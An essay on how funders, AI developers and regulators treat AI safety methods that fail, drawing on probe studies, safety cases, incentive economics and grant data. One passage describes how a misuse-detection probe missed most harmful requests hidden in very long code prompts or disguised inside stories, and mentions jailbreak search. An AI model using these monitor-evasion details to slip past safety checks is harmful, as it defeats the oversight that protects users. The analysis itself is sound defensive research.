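# How funders, developers and regulators treat unproven AI safety methods when they fail

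## What an unproven safety method is and the ways it can fail

An AI safety method is a technique for making an AI system safer or checking whether it is safe. Some methods act on the system itself, such as training a language model to refuse dangerous requests. Monitors are used to check the system while it is in use, for instance by scanning users' requests for signs of an attack. Evaluations test the system, usually before release. A method is unproven until someone has shown that it works under the conditions in which people would rely on it. Developers and funders often cannot wait for that proof.

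So the same decision recurs. Someone has paid for or adopted a method, the first results disappoint, and someone must choose whether to continue, change the method, stop, or (if they have the power) punish those responsible.

It matters who decides, because different decision-makers risk different losses. A philanthropic foundation risks its money and the other projects that money could have funded. A public funder risks the same and also has to answer to a government for it. Both can limit the damage in advance by keeping an option to abandon, which is the right to stop a project partway and spend the remaining money elsewhere. They can also make part of a grant a conditional tranche, paid only if the project meets stated conditions.

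Developers, the companies that build the systems, lose engineering time on a weak method, and if it fails unnoticed they may release something harmful. Many also publish a safety framework, a document listing the risks they test for and the safeguards they will apply, which makes it harder to drop a method quietly. Regulators risk writing a rule around a technique that turns out not to work. They can reduce that risk by requiring developers to follow the state of the art, which in law means the best methods currently available. They can also offer a safe harbour, a rule that shields a party from liability if it met stated conditions, but a badly chosen condition protects people who did something useless. Buyers, such as hospitals or ministries, often know the least about the method but still bear the consequences if it fails.

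### Five outcomes that go by the name of failure

The simplest failure is a null result, a finding that a method had no detectable benefit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from Google DeepMind. The researchers used a language model to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight other wordings of its instructions, saw no significant improvement and kept the existing wording.

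A method can also work but do worse than its baseline, the simpler or cheaper method that a new one must beat. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many features people can try to interpret, did worse than simpler detectors in tests at the same laboratory. A method can also only match its baseline. Kramár and colleagues built an elaborate search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), in which a model wrote an attack, received feedback and tried again. The search did not do significantly better than asking a model once, so they used the single request.

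Success in tests followed by failure in use is harder to spot, and the same project contains a striking example. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect one chosen concept from a model's internal activity. For each token (a word or a piece of one) the model produces a list of numbers, x. The probe multiplies that list by its learned weights, w, and averages the results over all n tokens of the prompt:

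score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The probe flags a prompt when its average score across the prompt's tokens exceeds a threshold. It missed 13.69% of attacks in prompts shorter than 10,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues then placed harmful requests among entire code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens, and the probe missed 99.13%. The averaging very likely explains most of the increase, because a harmful request of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one nine-hundredth of the tokens being averaged, and the rest are harmless code.

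Real-world use can differ from test conditions in more than prompt length. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) presents evidence that a model's output changes with its access to web search, so a safety score from a bare programming interface may not describe the product people use.

Other methods start out reliable but become less so over time. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a benchmark can become outdated. Its questions can leak into the training data of later models, or scores can rise until it no longer separates one model from another. What it measures can also change, as when the targets and vocabulary of hate speech shift but the dataset stays the same. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for bad intentions or errors in the reasoning a model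 writes before it answers or acts, has a similar weakness because the next model may write its reasoning differently.

Some methods lose their value without failing because circumstances change, and these are more fairly called "overtaken". In November 2025, the British research funder ARIA called off the selection of teams for one project because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities they were to develop, as its programme director explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

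These outcomes can look alike when a decision is made. Both figures are correct, but a manager who saw only the 99.13% would have classed linear probes as "no effect", while one who saw only the 13.69% might have deployed them immediately.

### Dropping a method too early, keeping it too long

The history of those probes shows that giving up on a method early can mean missing a way to fix it. Kramár and colleagues kept the basic idea, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, but changed how it adds up the evidence. The design they selected slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window and reports the highest average, so a short harmful passage counts in full however much code surrounds it. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although its training data contained only short prompts. Training an existing design on long prompts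 also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind then deployed in Gemini, its main language model. In one setup, the probe handled the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost, though the error bars are wide.

Redesigning the probe did not fix every failure. One redesign caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts, which would make it useless in a product. Even the selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised inside a story. The method has therefore proved useful on long prompts but remains unproven against an attacker who adapts.

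Benchmarks illustrate the opposite error. Li and colleagues find no established norms for when to retire one, and benchmarks have nothing like the version numbers and deprecation notices of software libraries, so researchers go on citing them and reusing their data long after the original conditions have changed. Interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks also gave Li and colleagues a reason why nobody steps in: it is hard to withdraw a benchmark without knowing who uses it. One developer had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether anyone had adopted it.

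In their own safety evaluations, the industry developers relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback, and did not use published benchmarks. The sample was five people whom the researchers found through professional networks and social media, so it can't show how common any of this is.

In ordinary research, keeping a bad method too long wastes money and some years of people's work. Funders accept a certain amount of that as the price of exploration, which means trying a method of unknown value instead of using one whose value is known. With a safety method there is another cost, and a little arithmetic shows how much it can change the decision. Let p be the probability that the method works, B the benefit if it does, C the cost of keeping it, and R the harm that follows if it does not work and people rely on it anyway. Keeping it is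 worthwhile when

pB − C − (1 − p)R > 0, or equivalently p > (C + R) / (B + R).

In an invented example, C is 1 and B is 10. If nobody relies on the method, R is zero, and carrying on is justified when the chance of success exceeds 10%. If people do rely on it and their misplaced reliance would do harm of 10, the chance has to exceed 55%, even though the method itself is the same.

R comes from relying on a method and hardly at all from researching it. A funder can reasonably keep paying for work on a method that a developer ought to stop trusting, so "continue or stop" is often two decisions that people treat as one.

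One objection is that a weak safeguard may be better than none. If a probe catches half of the attacks and has no replacement, removing it lets that half through, so B has to include the harm that even a poor method prevents. The arithmetic seems right to me, but the objection holds only while everyone knows that the probe catches half of the attacks.

### False assurance

False assurance is the belief that a system is safe because of a method that has not made it safe. The best-documented case is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. After the aircraft refuelled in the air, leaking fuel met a hot pipe and caught fire, and all 14 people on board died. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013), who led the inquiry, traces the accident through seven steps over 30 years, beginning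 with a poor design in the 1960s and a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

A later step was a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers in 2004 and 2005. The manufacturers produced a great deal of paperwork to support the aircraft's safety but missed obvious risks.

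The safety case did not cause the leak, and six other steps contributed to the loss. But it should have revealed the danger, and officials assumed they could relax once they had outsourced it. Haddon-Cave calls the general condition "paper safety". He advises anyone who outsources such work to remain an "intelligent customer" and not outsource the thinking along with the task. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) went further and called safety cases, as the military then practised them, "positively dangerous".

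AI developers have since adopted safety cases, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their frameworks. They object that AI developers mostly argue, shortly before release, that testers found no dangerous behaviour, whereas aerospace engineers argue from decisions they made throughout an aircraft's development and use test results as one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues grant that the AI work includes rigorous evaluations, but still think it could slide into paper safety. Their warning draws on the experience of older industries, which may not carry over to AI. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* reproduces a passage in which Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that an adequate safety case is very difficult to produce or to review effectively.

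Benchmarks can mislead in much the same way. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how people treat a result that is valid in a narrow test as evidence of broader safety, until the score becomes the working justification for release. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also judges current benchmarks incomplete and unreliable for assessing safety in deployment. One benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues thought that companies often publish safety benchmarks as publicity, and another worried that these benchmarks give model developers "a false sense" of safety.

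*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends supplementing or replacing benchmark-only evaluation with safety cases. Given what happened with the Nimrod, that looks like a remedy only if someone independent reads the safety case and is free to reject it. Otherwise a regulator may rely on the developer's document and a buyer may rely on the regulator, which gives each a reason to check less than it would alone.

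### How research directions start and fade

A 2026 dataset contains few clear endings among AI safety research directions. Its single author logged 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, sorted them into 18 directions, and concluded that directions rarely end outright. More often, another line of work absorbs them or they slip into the background. If funders, developers and regulators regularly stopped methods that did not work, there should be more clear endings.

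Reward modelling, which tries to learn from people what an AI system should aim for, is the main example of absorption. Its last separate event in the dataset dates from 2017. By then it was turning into reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This became a standard way to train commercial language models, so preprints matching a keyword search for the technique and its relatives rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, faded instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where it began, turned to communications and policy in 2024, though some papers still appear. The dataset records 11 changes of course by organisations and only three closures.

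The evidence is weaker than the totals make it appear. The author names only two absorbed directions and two faded ones, a small sample for concluding that one outcome is more common than the other. The author also searched recent years far more thoroughly than early ones, so the number of events partly reflects how hard the author looked. The keyword counts are similarly skewed because the author widened the search terms over time. The explanations for why a direction rose or fell are the author's interpretation.

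A safety method may be absorbed into ordinary engineering because it worked, or only because it was useful for something else, such as making a product more pleasant to use. Once absorbed, it no longer comes up for renewal as a safety project, so people may never be prompted to ask whether it still makes anything safer.

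## Why funding rules change which methods researchers try

If a funder stops paying after a poor first result, researchers may learn to propose methods that already work, which would leave the field with few failures but also few new methods. Economists have modeled how such a rule changes researchers' choices and have tested parts of the theory on American biomedical and energy research. None of their evidence comes from AI safety, where it is much harder to tell whether a method has succeeded.

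### A model with two periods

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known method, try a new one or do no real work. The known method has a known probability of success, p. The new method's probability of success is unknown. Its expected chance of success on the first try, q, is lower than p, but a single success would raise that estimate to q′, which is higher than p.

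Using the known method twice gives 2p expected successes. The alternative is to start with the new method, keep it if it succeeds and go back to the known one if it fails. That plan is better when

q + q × q′ + (1 − q) × p > 2p, or equivalently q > p / (1 + q′ − p).

Suppose a known method succeeds half the time, and a new method has a 40% chance of being good. If it is good, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if it is bad, 10% of the time. The new method's chance of succeeding at the first attempt is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, lower than the known method's 0.5.

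The first result changes that estimate a great deal. After a success, the probability that the method is good rises from 0.4 to about 0.86, and its expected success rate to about 0.79. After a failure, the probability that it is good drops to about 0.07 and the expected success rate to about 0.155. Over both periods the trial gives

0.42 + 0.42 × 0.786 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 1.04

expected successes, against 1.00 for using the known method twice. The researcher gives up 0.08 of a success in the first period to gain 0.12 in the second.

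All of that gain comes from being able to abandon the new method. A team that had to use it in both periods would average only 0.84 successes, so such a team should never start. Manso points out that more time also helps, because researchers can use what they learned from the trial for longer. With a third period in the example, the expected number of successes is 1.67 with the trial and 1.50 without it.

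If the first attempt fails, the funder should drop the new method, since its chance of success is 0.155, far below the known method's 0.5. But the funder should keep the researcher, who was right to try the new method and can still use the known one. Many renewal rules make this difficult because a single decision covers both the method and the researcher.

### What a renewal rule rewards

If the funder renews only researchers who succeed in the first period, the known method gives a 0.50 chance of renewal and the new one 0.42. Trying the new method also no longer produces more expected successes, because a researcher who fails has no second period in which to go back to the known method. Both plans now give 0.75 expected successes. A researcher with any other reason to want renewal, such as avoiding layoffs, will choose the known method.

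The funder could recover the lost output by hiring someone else for the second period. But this doesn't help the first researcher, who can foresee being replaced and will still avoid the trial.

Moving the review to the end of the second period helps less than one might expect, because the benefit depends heavily on what the reviewers ask for.

| What the researcher must show to be renewed | Known method twice | New method first, reverting after a failure |
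|---|---|---|
| Success in the first period | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| At least one success in two periods | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Success in both periods | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Even with a longer grant, researchers are better off using the known method if reviewers only want to see that something worked. Trying an unproven method becomes the better choice when reviewers ask for a result that the known method seldom produces.

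Manso works out what a funder should pay for when it can see a researcher's results but not how the researcher got them. The known method is more likely to produce an early success, so paying for one encourages the researcher to avoid trying the new method. The cheapest contract that gets the new method tried therefore pays for two successes and for a success that follows a failure, but not for an early success on its own.

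For example, suppose a researcher needs 1 unit of pay to offset the effort of each period of real work, whichever method it uses, and an idle researcher succeeds 20% of the time by luck. Manso's formulas then give a payment of about 5.9 units for two successes, about 3.3 for a failure followed by a success, and nothing for a success followed by a failure. Someone who recovers from a bad start therefore earns more than someone whose early success did not last. The model assumes the researcher is indifferent to risk, so risk aversion doesn't explain this protection against early failure.

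A flat reward of 3.3 for every success would barely make running the trial worthwhile. The researcher would gain an extra 0.13 by running it, but that gain would disappear if the new method took 10% more effort than the known one.

The funder should even pay for an early failure when a new method is so likely to fail at first that the failure is better evidence of an honest trial than two successes would be. In the invented example, a first-period failure is 1.16 times as likely under the trial as under the known method, while two successes are 1.32 times as likely. Two successes are therefore the better evidence, and the funder only needs to tolerate the early failure.

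The funder also has to keep its word. Once a trial has failed, the funder may save money by letting the researcher go, and a researcher who expects this will not run the trial. Manso shows that a series of short contracts cannot match a single long one. A reward for success in the first period draws the researcher back to the known method, and a reward for failure in that period also pays a researcher who does no work. Short contracts make it more expensive to get a researcher to run a trial, and in some versions of the model they cannot do so at all.

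The threat of dismissal can still be useful to funders because it also discourages idleness. Manso finds that the threat pushes researchers towards the known method if the new one takes much more effort. If the main danger is that they do nothing, the threat can make it cheaper for funders to get the new method tried.

In *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), his summary of this work, Manso lists tenure, debtor-friendly bankruptcy laws and golden parachutes (payments to executives who lose their jobs) as arrangements that protect people after a failure. He also describes a laboratory experiment he ran with Florian Ederer, in which tolerating early failure and rewarding later success encouraged people to innovate. Such an experiment can test the logic, but it cannot show how scientists who run laboratories will behave.

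### Biomedical scientists on lenient and strict terms

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, though he believed his funding would end if it failed. The method worked, and the NIH's 1984 review of his renewal application began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". He shared a Nobel prize for the research in 2007.

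If incentives matter, most scientists in his position would have followed the advice. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tested the effect of incentives by comparing two ways of funding biomedical research. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, supports a defined project for three to five years, and the NIH is not very forgiving of failure when it decides on renewals. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit funder, chooses people instead of projects. It appoints them for about five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. Anyone it drops gets two more years of declining support.

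HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. Scientists' achievements did not significantly affect the first decision but did affect the second, which is roughly the timing in Manso's contract. For renewal, investigators submit only their five best papers from the past five years, though they publish 29 on average. This makes the review closer to the bottom row of the table above than to the middle one.

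The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group initially included 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but still depended on grants from the NIH and other funders. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as gender, career stage, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and past highly cited papers. They removed people without a reasonable counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. Their preferred estimates also compare how each group's output changed after the appointment date, which cancels out lasting differences between individuals.

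By those estimates, the appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. The number of papers among the most cited 5% rose by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% rose by 96%. The investigators' topics also changed. They used newer keywords, and the overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers was about 10% smaller than it was for the prize winners.

Investigators also had more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 35% and take it as a sign that these scientists took bigger risks, since flops should not have increased if the committee had merely picked rising stars. But total papers rose by 39%, so the share that flopped may not have changed. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because they come from different statistical methods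 and the one for flops lacks the before-and-after correction. The near-doubling of top papers is harder to explain by the rise in total papers alone.

Selection is still a problem because HHMI tended to appoint scientists whose output was already climbing, and weighting can only correct for what the researchers could measure. Azoulay and colleagues accept that the committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to change direction anyway. HHMI's research budgets were also generous, and per dollar its investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The money came with longer terms, more freedom, better feedback and a lenient first review, so the study is decent evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for any one part of it.

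The timing of the effect may be the most useful result for a funder. The two groups' output stayed similar for three years after the appointments and diverged only after four or five. Anyone who evaluated the programme at year three would have reported a null result.

### Which NIH grants get renewed

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tested directly whether NIH reviewers penalize risk, which the comparison with HHMI cannot establish. They studied 103,164 cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. Because there is no agreed measure of scientific risk, they used four, all based on the papers each grant produced. They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for the characteristics of the scientist, the institution and the grant.

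| Sign of risk taking | Fall in renewal rate, percentage points | Fall relative to the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results, very good or very bad | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupts earlier findings | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A turn away from the scientist's own past work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Distance from what others in the field study | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Grants for more novel work, by contrast, had higher renewal rates. Reviewers apparently prefer new topics to uncertain ones. The penalty for risk was larger in novel areas of research and for inexperienced investigators. Much of AI safety would fit that description, though applying a finding from American biomedicine to a different field is a guess.

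Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only grants that had already been funded once, so they regard their figures as a lower bound, since scientists who expect a penalty may never propose the risky project. In a survey of researchers supported by another programme, Fast Grants, 78% said they would change their research significantly if they were free of funders' demands. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but they also suggest that funding rules affect what researchers work on.

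The penalty may be reasonable. Perhaps a grant that produced poor results should end, and public funders have to show steady progress to the politicians who fund them. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some extra scrutiny may be justified, but they suspect that it goes too far, partly because the riskier grants that did win renewal led to papers that patents cited more often. However, their study is observational, and they assume that a project that was risky in one cycle remains risky in the next.

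These numbers are also hard to interpret using Manso's model, because an R01 renewal extends a line of research. Reviewers who refuse one may be right to abandon a method that has little chance left, as in the invented example, where the estimate fell to 0.155. The refusal does harm if the scientist has no other way to keep working. The renewal rate alone doesn't show whether a funder is dropping weak methods or the people who tried them.

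### Stopping projects partway at ARPA-E

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) keeps the two decisions further apart. Its programme directors are technical experts who serve terms of about three years. They meet each funded team at least once a quarter and can change its targets, budget and timetable, or recommend ending the project.

ARPA-E's program directors also take on more risk when they choose projects. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which draws on internal data that Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed, found that 49% of the chosen projects would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by reviewers' scores. Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to pick those on which the reviewers disagreed. These choices had not led to worse outcomes so far, although too few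 projects had been completed for a proper statistical test.

The average award was $2.3 million. Each quarter, the director rated the project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a major one and might not recover. Across all projects and quarters, 55% of the ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red.

ARPA-E rarely abandoned projects outright. The National Academies report that it ended 25 of 440 projects early, or just under 6%. The same chapter also counts only 234 completed projects, so the share among finished work could be nearer 11%. Changes to projects were far more common. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the true figure is probably higher because the agency's database did not record changes to the content or date of existing milestones. On average, directors added a net $0.2 million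 and half a year to each project.

Missed milestones were the most common reason for ending a project, and all but three of the terminated projects were rated red when they ended. But about a third of the projects rated red in any given quarter moved up to yellow or green by the next, and some that stayed red for several quarters recovered and ran their full term. A fixed rule, such as ending every project after two red quarters in a row, would have stopped those projects early. Work can slow for reasons unrelated to the technology, and the National Academies give the example of a lead scientist who falls ill for a few months.

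About 70% of projects changed directors at least once. These changes had no detectable relationship with early termination, although a new director might be expected to end a project more readily, having no pride invested in it.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a later study of the agency's data, found that staff often adjusted projects, especially their timetables, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. They therefore used their powers more to limit losses than to give successful projects more money. Projects that staff had cut back were less likely to produce papers, patents or similar short-term results than projects that ended up the same size without being cut. Staff may have correctly picked out the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have done the damage, and the comparison can't show which.

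It is also unclear whether this style of management improves results overall. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups*, found that start-ups with ARPA-E money had a strong lead in innovation over every comparison group. They did better in business than applicants the agency had rejected, but not detectably better than other clean-energy start-ups. Here too, the start-ups received money and active management together, which makes the effects hard to separate.

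ARPA-E can end a team's grant after any bad quarter, like the strict funder Manso warns about, but its directors usually responded to a missed milestone by finding out what the team had learned and then changing or dropping the target. That is close to abandoning a method while keeping the researcher. HHMI does this by letting the scientist decide whether to change methods, which makes sense when the scientist knows most about what is failing. ARPA-E's approach depends on a director who understands the work well enough to judge whether a bad quarter means the idea is bad.

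### When nobody can be sure that a method worked

Manso's model assumes that the researcher and the funder both see, at the end of each period, whether the method succeeded. ARPA-E can measure how a battery performs, but a safety method may pass its tests and still fail in use, as the averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues did on very long prompts.

Even a modest share of hidden failures can make a trial not worth running. In the invented example, if a fraction f of the new method's failures look like successes, the team sometimes keeps a method it should drop, and the trial gives 1.04 − 0.2f expected successes. Once one failure in five goes unnoticed, the trial is no better than using the known method twice. This calculation leaves out the harm from relying on a method that has failed, so in practice the limit would be lower.

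Manso's contract could also make such failures harder to find. It pays most for repeated success, and the researcher in the model can be idle but cannot fake a result. Safety researchers, however, often choose their own tests, so a large reward for a second success makes a benchmark that the method is sure to pass attractive even to honest researchers. A funder that wants to tolerate failure in safety research therefore needs some say over the tests, ideally before the results are known.

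How much this matters varies across the field. A team can measure a probe's miss rate on unseen prompts within a quarter, and an ARPA-E director could use that number to judge the project. Agent foundations has no comparable measure, so a funder there has to ask experts to judge a few best pieces of work, as HHMI does. That approach is only as good as the experts' sense of what makes a system safer.

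The HHMI evidence has a related weakness when applied to safety, because it counts highly cited papers as hits. Li and colleagues found that researchers keep citing outdated safety benchmarks, so citations are a poor sign that a safety method works. The finding that HHMI's scientists moved to newer topics applies more easily to safety, because it concerns what they tried, whether or not it succeeded.

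The pace of AI development is a separate problem. The gap between HHMI's scientists and the others took four or five years to appear, and AI systems change a great deal in that time. In the invented example, the trial gives up 0.08 now for 0.12 later. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that events will make both methods worthless before the second period, the trial is no longer worthwhile. ARIA's cancelled project shows that this can happen. The sensible response is to make long commitments to people and short ones to methods, though the funder must then trust researchers whose results it cannot easily check.

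However, Manso notes that a whole team benefits when one member discovers a better method, so a team should explore more and accept more early losses than an individual would. If one group in the example tries the new method while a second uses the known one and watches, the first can expect 1.04 successes and the second 1.12, because the second learns from the trial without bearing the early losses. Each group would therefore rather watch, but if both wait, neither learns anything about the new method. A funder that supports both has good reason to pay one of them to go first.

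The watching group has to hear how the trial went. If the method failed and the group never heard about it, the group might reasonably run the same trial over the next two periods, expecting 1.04 successes but getting 0.64 on average.

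## How funders choose, size and stop their bets on safety research

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, pays for most of the AI safety research that philanthropy supports. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

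Rough public estimates put giving by the main philanthropic funders at about $550 million in 2025, with around 70% from Coefficient Giving. The estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, with a little over half from Coefficient Giving. Much of the change comes from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. Many of the figures are guesses, Longview's 2026 total is double what it gave in half a year, and money that one funder passes to another can count twice. The estimates leave out government funding and developers' spending on their own safety teams.

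When such a large funder drops a method, there may be no other funder to support it. Suppose a funder wrongly turns down good methods 30% of the time. If it is the only funder, the field loses 30% of its good methods. If three funders judge independently, the field loses a good method only when all three reject it, which happens 2.7% of the time. But bad methods also get three chances. If each funder wrongly accepts 30% of them, a bad method has about a 66% chance of being funded by at least one. Funding more bad methods in order to lose fewer good ones is probably worthwhile for research that nobody yet relies on.

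Funders consider what other funders are likely to do. Manifund, a small funder that gives individuals budgets to hand out as grants, complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay so that it can save its own money. A reader of that complaint recalled grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) writing that they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to support it. This evidence is second-hand, but if the habit is common, a method that Coefficient Giving has supported for years may have no other funder who knows it well.

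Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams specialise by theme and spread their bets across different guesses about how soon AI will transform society, while one team plans for that to happen within a few years. The teams can disagree about a method, but they share an employer and its main donors.

### Hits and quick decisions

Open Philanthropy described its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little for the chance that a few will achieve a great deal. If ten grants cost $1 million each, and one produces $20 million of value while the other nine produce nothing, the portfolio still produces twice what it cost. A funder who stopped after three or four failures would probably have missed the grant that succeeded.

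It takes a long time to tell bad luck from bad judgement. A funder whose grants each have a 5% chance of being a hit will see no hits in 20 grants about 36% of the time. A funder with no ability to pick winners would also see none. The approach also assumes that somebody can recognise a hit, which is hard with safety methods.

Coefficient Giving makes decisions much faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It says it is hurrying mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money worth more to them now than in two years.

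The strength of that argument depends on how much time is left. Suppose three more months of investigation would raise the chance of picking a good project from 30% to 33%. If the research can only matter for the next two years, the delay uses up an eighth of that time. A 33% chance of seven-eighths of the benefit is worth about 29% of the full benefit, slightly less than the 30% from funding immediately. With ten years left, the delay uses up only a fortieth of the time, and the extra investigation is worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the money a funder saves when a longer investigation exposes a bad project, which grows with the size of the grant.

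The grants have also become larger. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks, an area that includes AI and biosecurity, date from 2026. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. So the foundation can decide within weeks to support an organization for years. It says it wants to give generously to teams it believes in, which is close to the Howard Hughes model. Under that model, researchers make most of the decisions to drop a method, and the funder may hear about them only afterwards.

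In an older example, Open Philanthropy kept funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) despite doubts about its work. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, although most of the reviewers it asked to read MIRI's papers were unimpressed by the research or doubted that it would reduce the risks from AI. A year later it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of a MIRI paper on how an idealised reasoner could assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. It gave another $7.7 million in 2020.

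MIRI itself came to believe that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, so in 2024 it turned to communications and policy.

### What the Resolution grant depends on

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution aims to find more reliable ways of making advanced AI act as people intend. It combines mathematical theory with experiments and uses AI systems to speed up both. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

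Coefficient Giving will pay Resolution a base of $108 million. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on a combination of how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions protect the funder from paying for researchers who are never hired or computing power that goes unused.

Neither condition depends on whether the method works. Resolution can still qualify for the full $160 million if it hires well, needs the computers and finds after two years that its approach is hopeless. A small team that makes a breakthrough cheaply may not qualify for the rest of the money.

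A scientific condition would be hard to write, because Resolution aims either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. It makes sense to count obstacles as an acceptable result, because researchers who lose money by reporting a dead end have a motive to keep quiet about it. A proof that some family of methods can't work could also save other groups years of effort.

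But almost anything can then pass for a result. A useful obstacle is specific, such as a theorem that rules out a class of methods or an experiment showing a failure that others can reproduce. Slow progress alone could mean that the problem is hard or that the team chose badly.

Resolution argues that theory offers more sources of ground truth than experiments aimed at raising a score. That is partly right, since others can check whether a proof is correct. But a correct proof may rest on assumptions that no real AI system satisfies, and checking the proof would not reveal this.

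Coefficient Giving could still make the tranche depend on how Resolution treats its own evidence. Resolution could state in advance which results would make it abandon each research area, and outside reviewers could later check whether those results had occurred. Coefficient Giving could then release the tranche if Resolution had followed the procedure, whether the method succeeded or failed. This would avoid the problem that Manso found with paying for early success. The procedure would take some time, and rigid stopping rules could end a project that only needed a small repair, as the recovery of some of ARPA-E's "red" projects suggests.

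Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources after it has demonstrated success. New funders could provide the independent judgement that is missing now if they examine the research and do not treat the first $160 million as evidence that it works.

### When later funding counts as success

Manifund has made almost the same inference about a smaller organisation. In August 2023, four of the people it had given budgets to granted $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that studied how a model's internal structure develops during training. Other funders followed, including SFF and Coefficient Giving. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution.

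Manifund then estimated what the first donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023. At that ratio, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on all such grants to date. Manifund uses the comparison to raise money for its next round.

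The claim that one grant paid for everything is sensitive to the assumptions, as small changes to Manifund's calculation show.

| Change to the calculation | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8 million |
| Only the $108 million base counts | $5.15 million |
| Each later year's donors take a fifth of the shares | $3.9 million |

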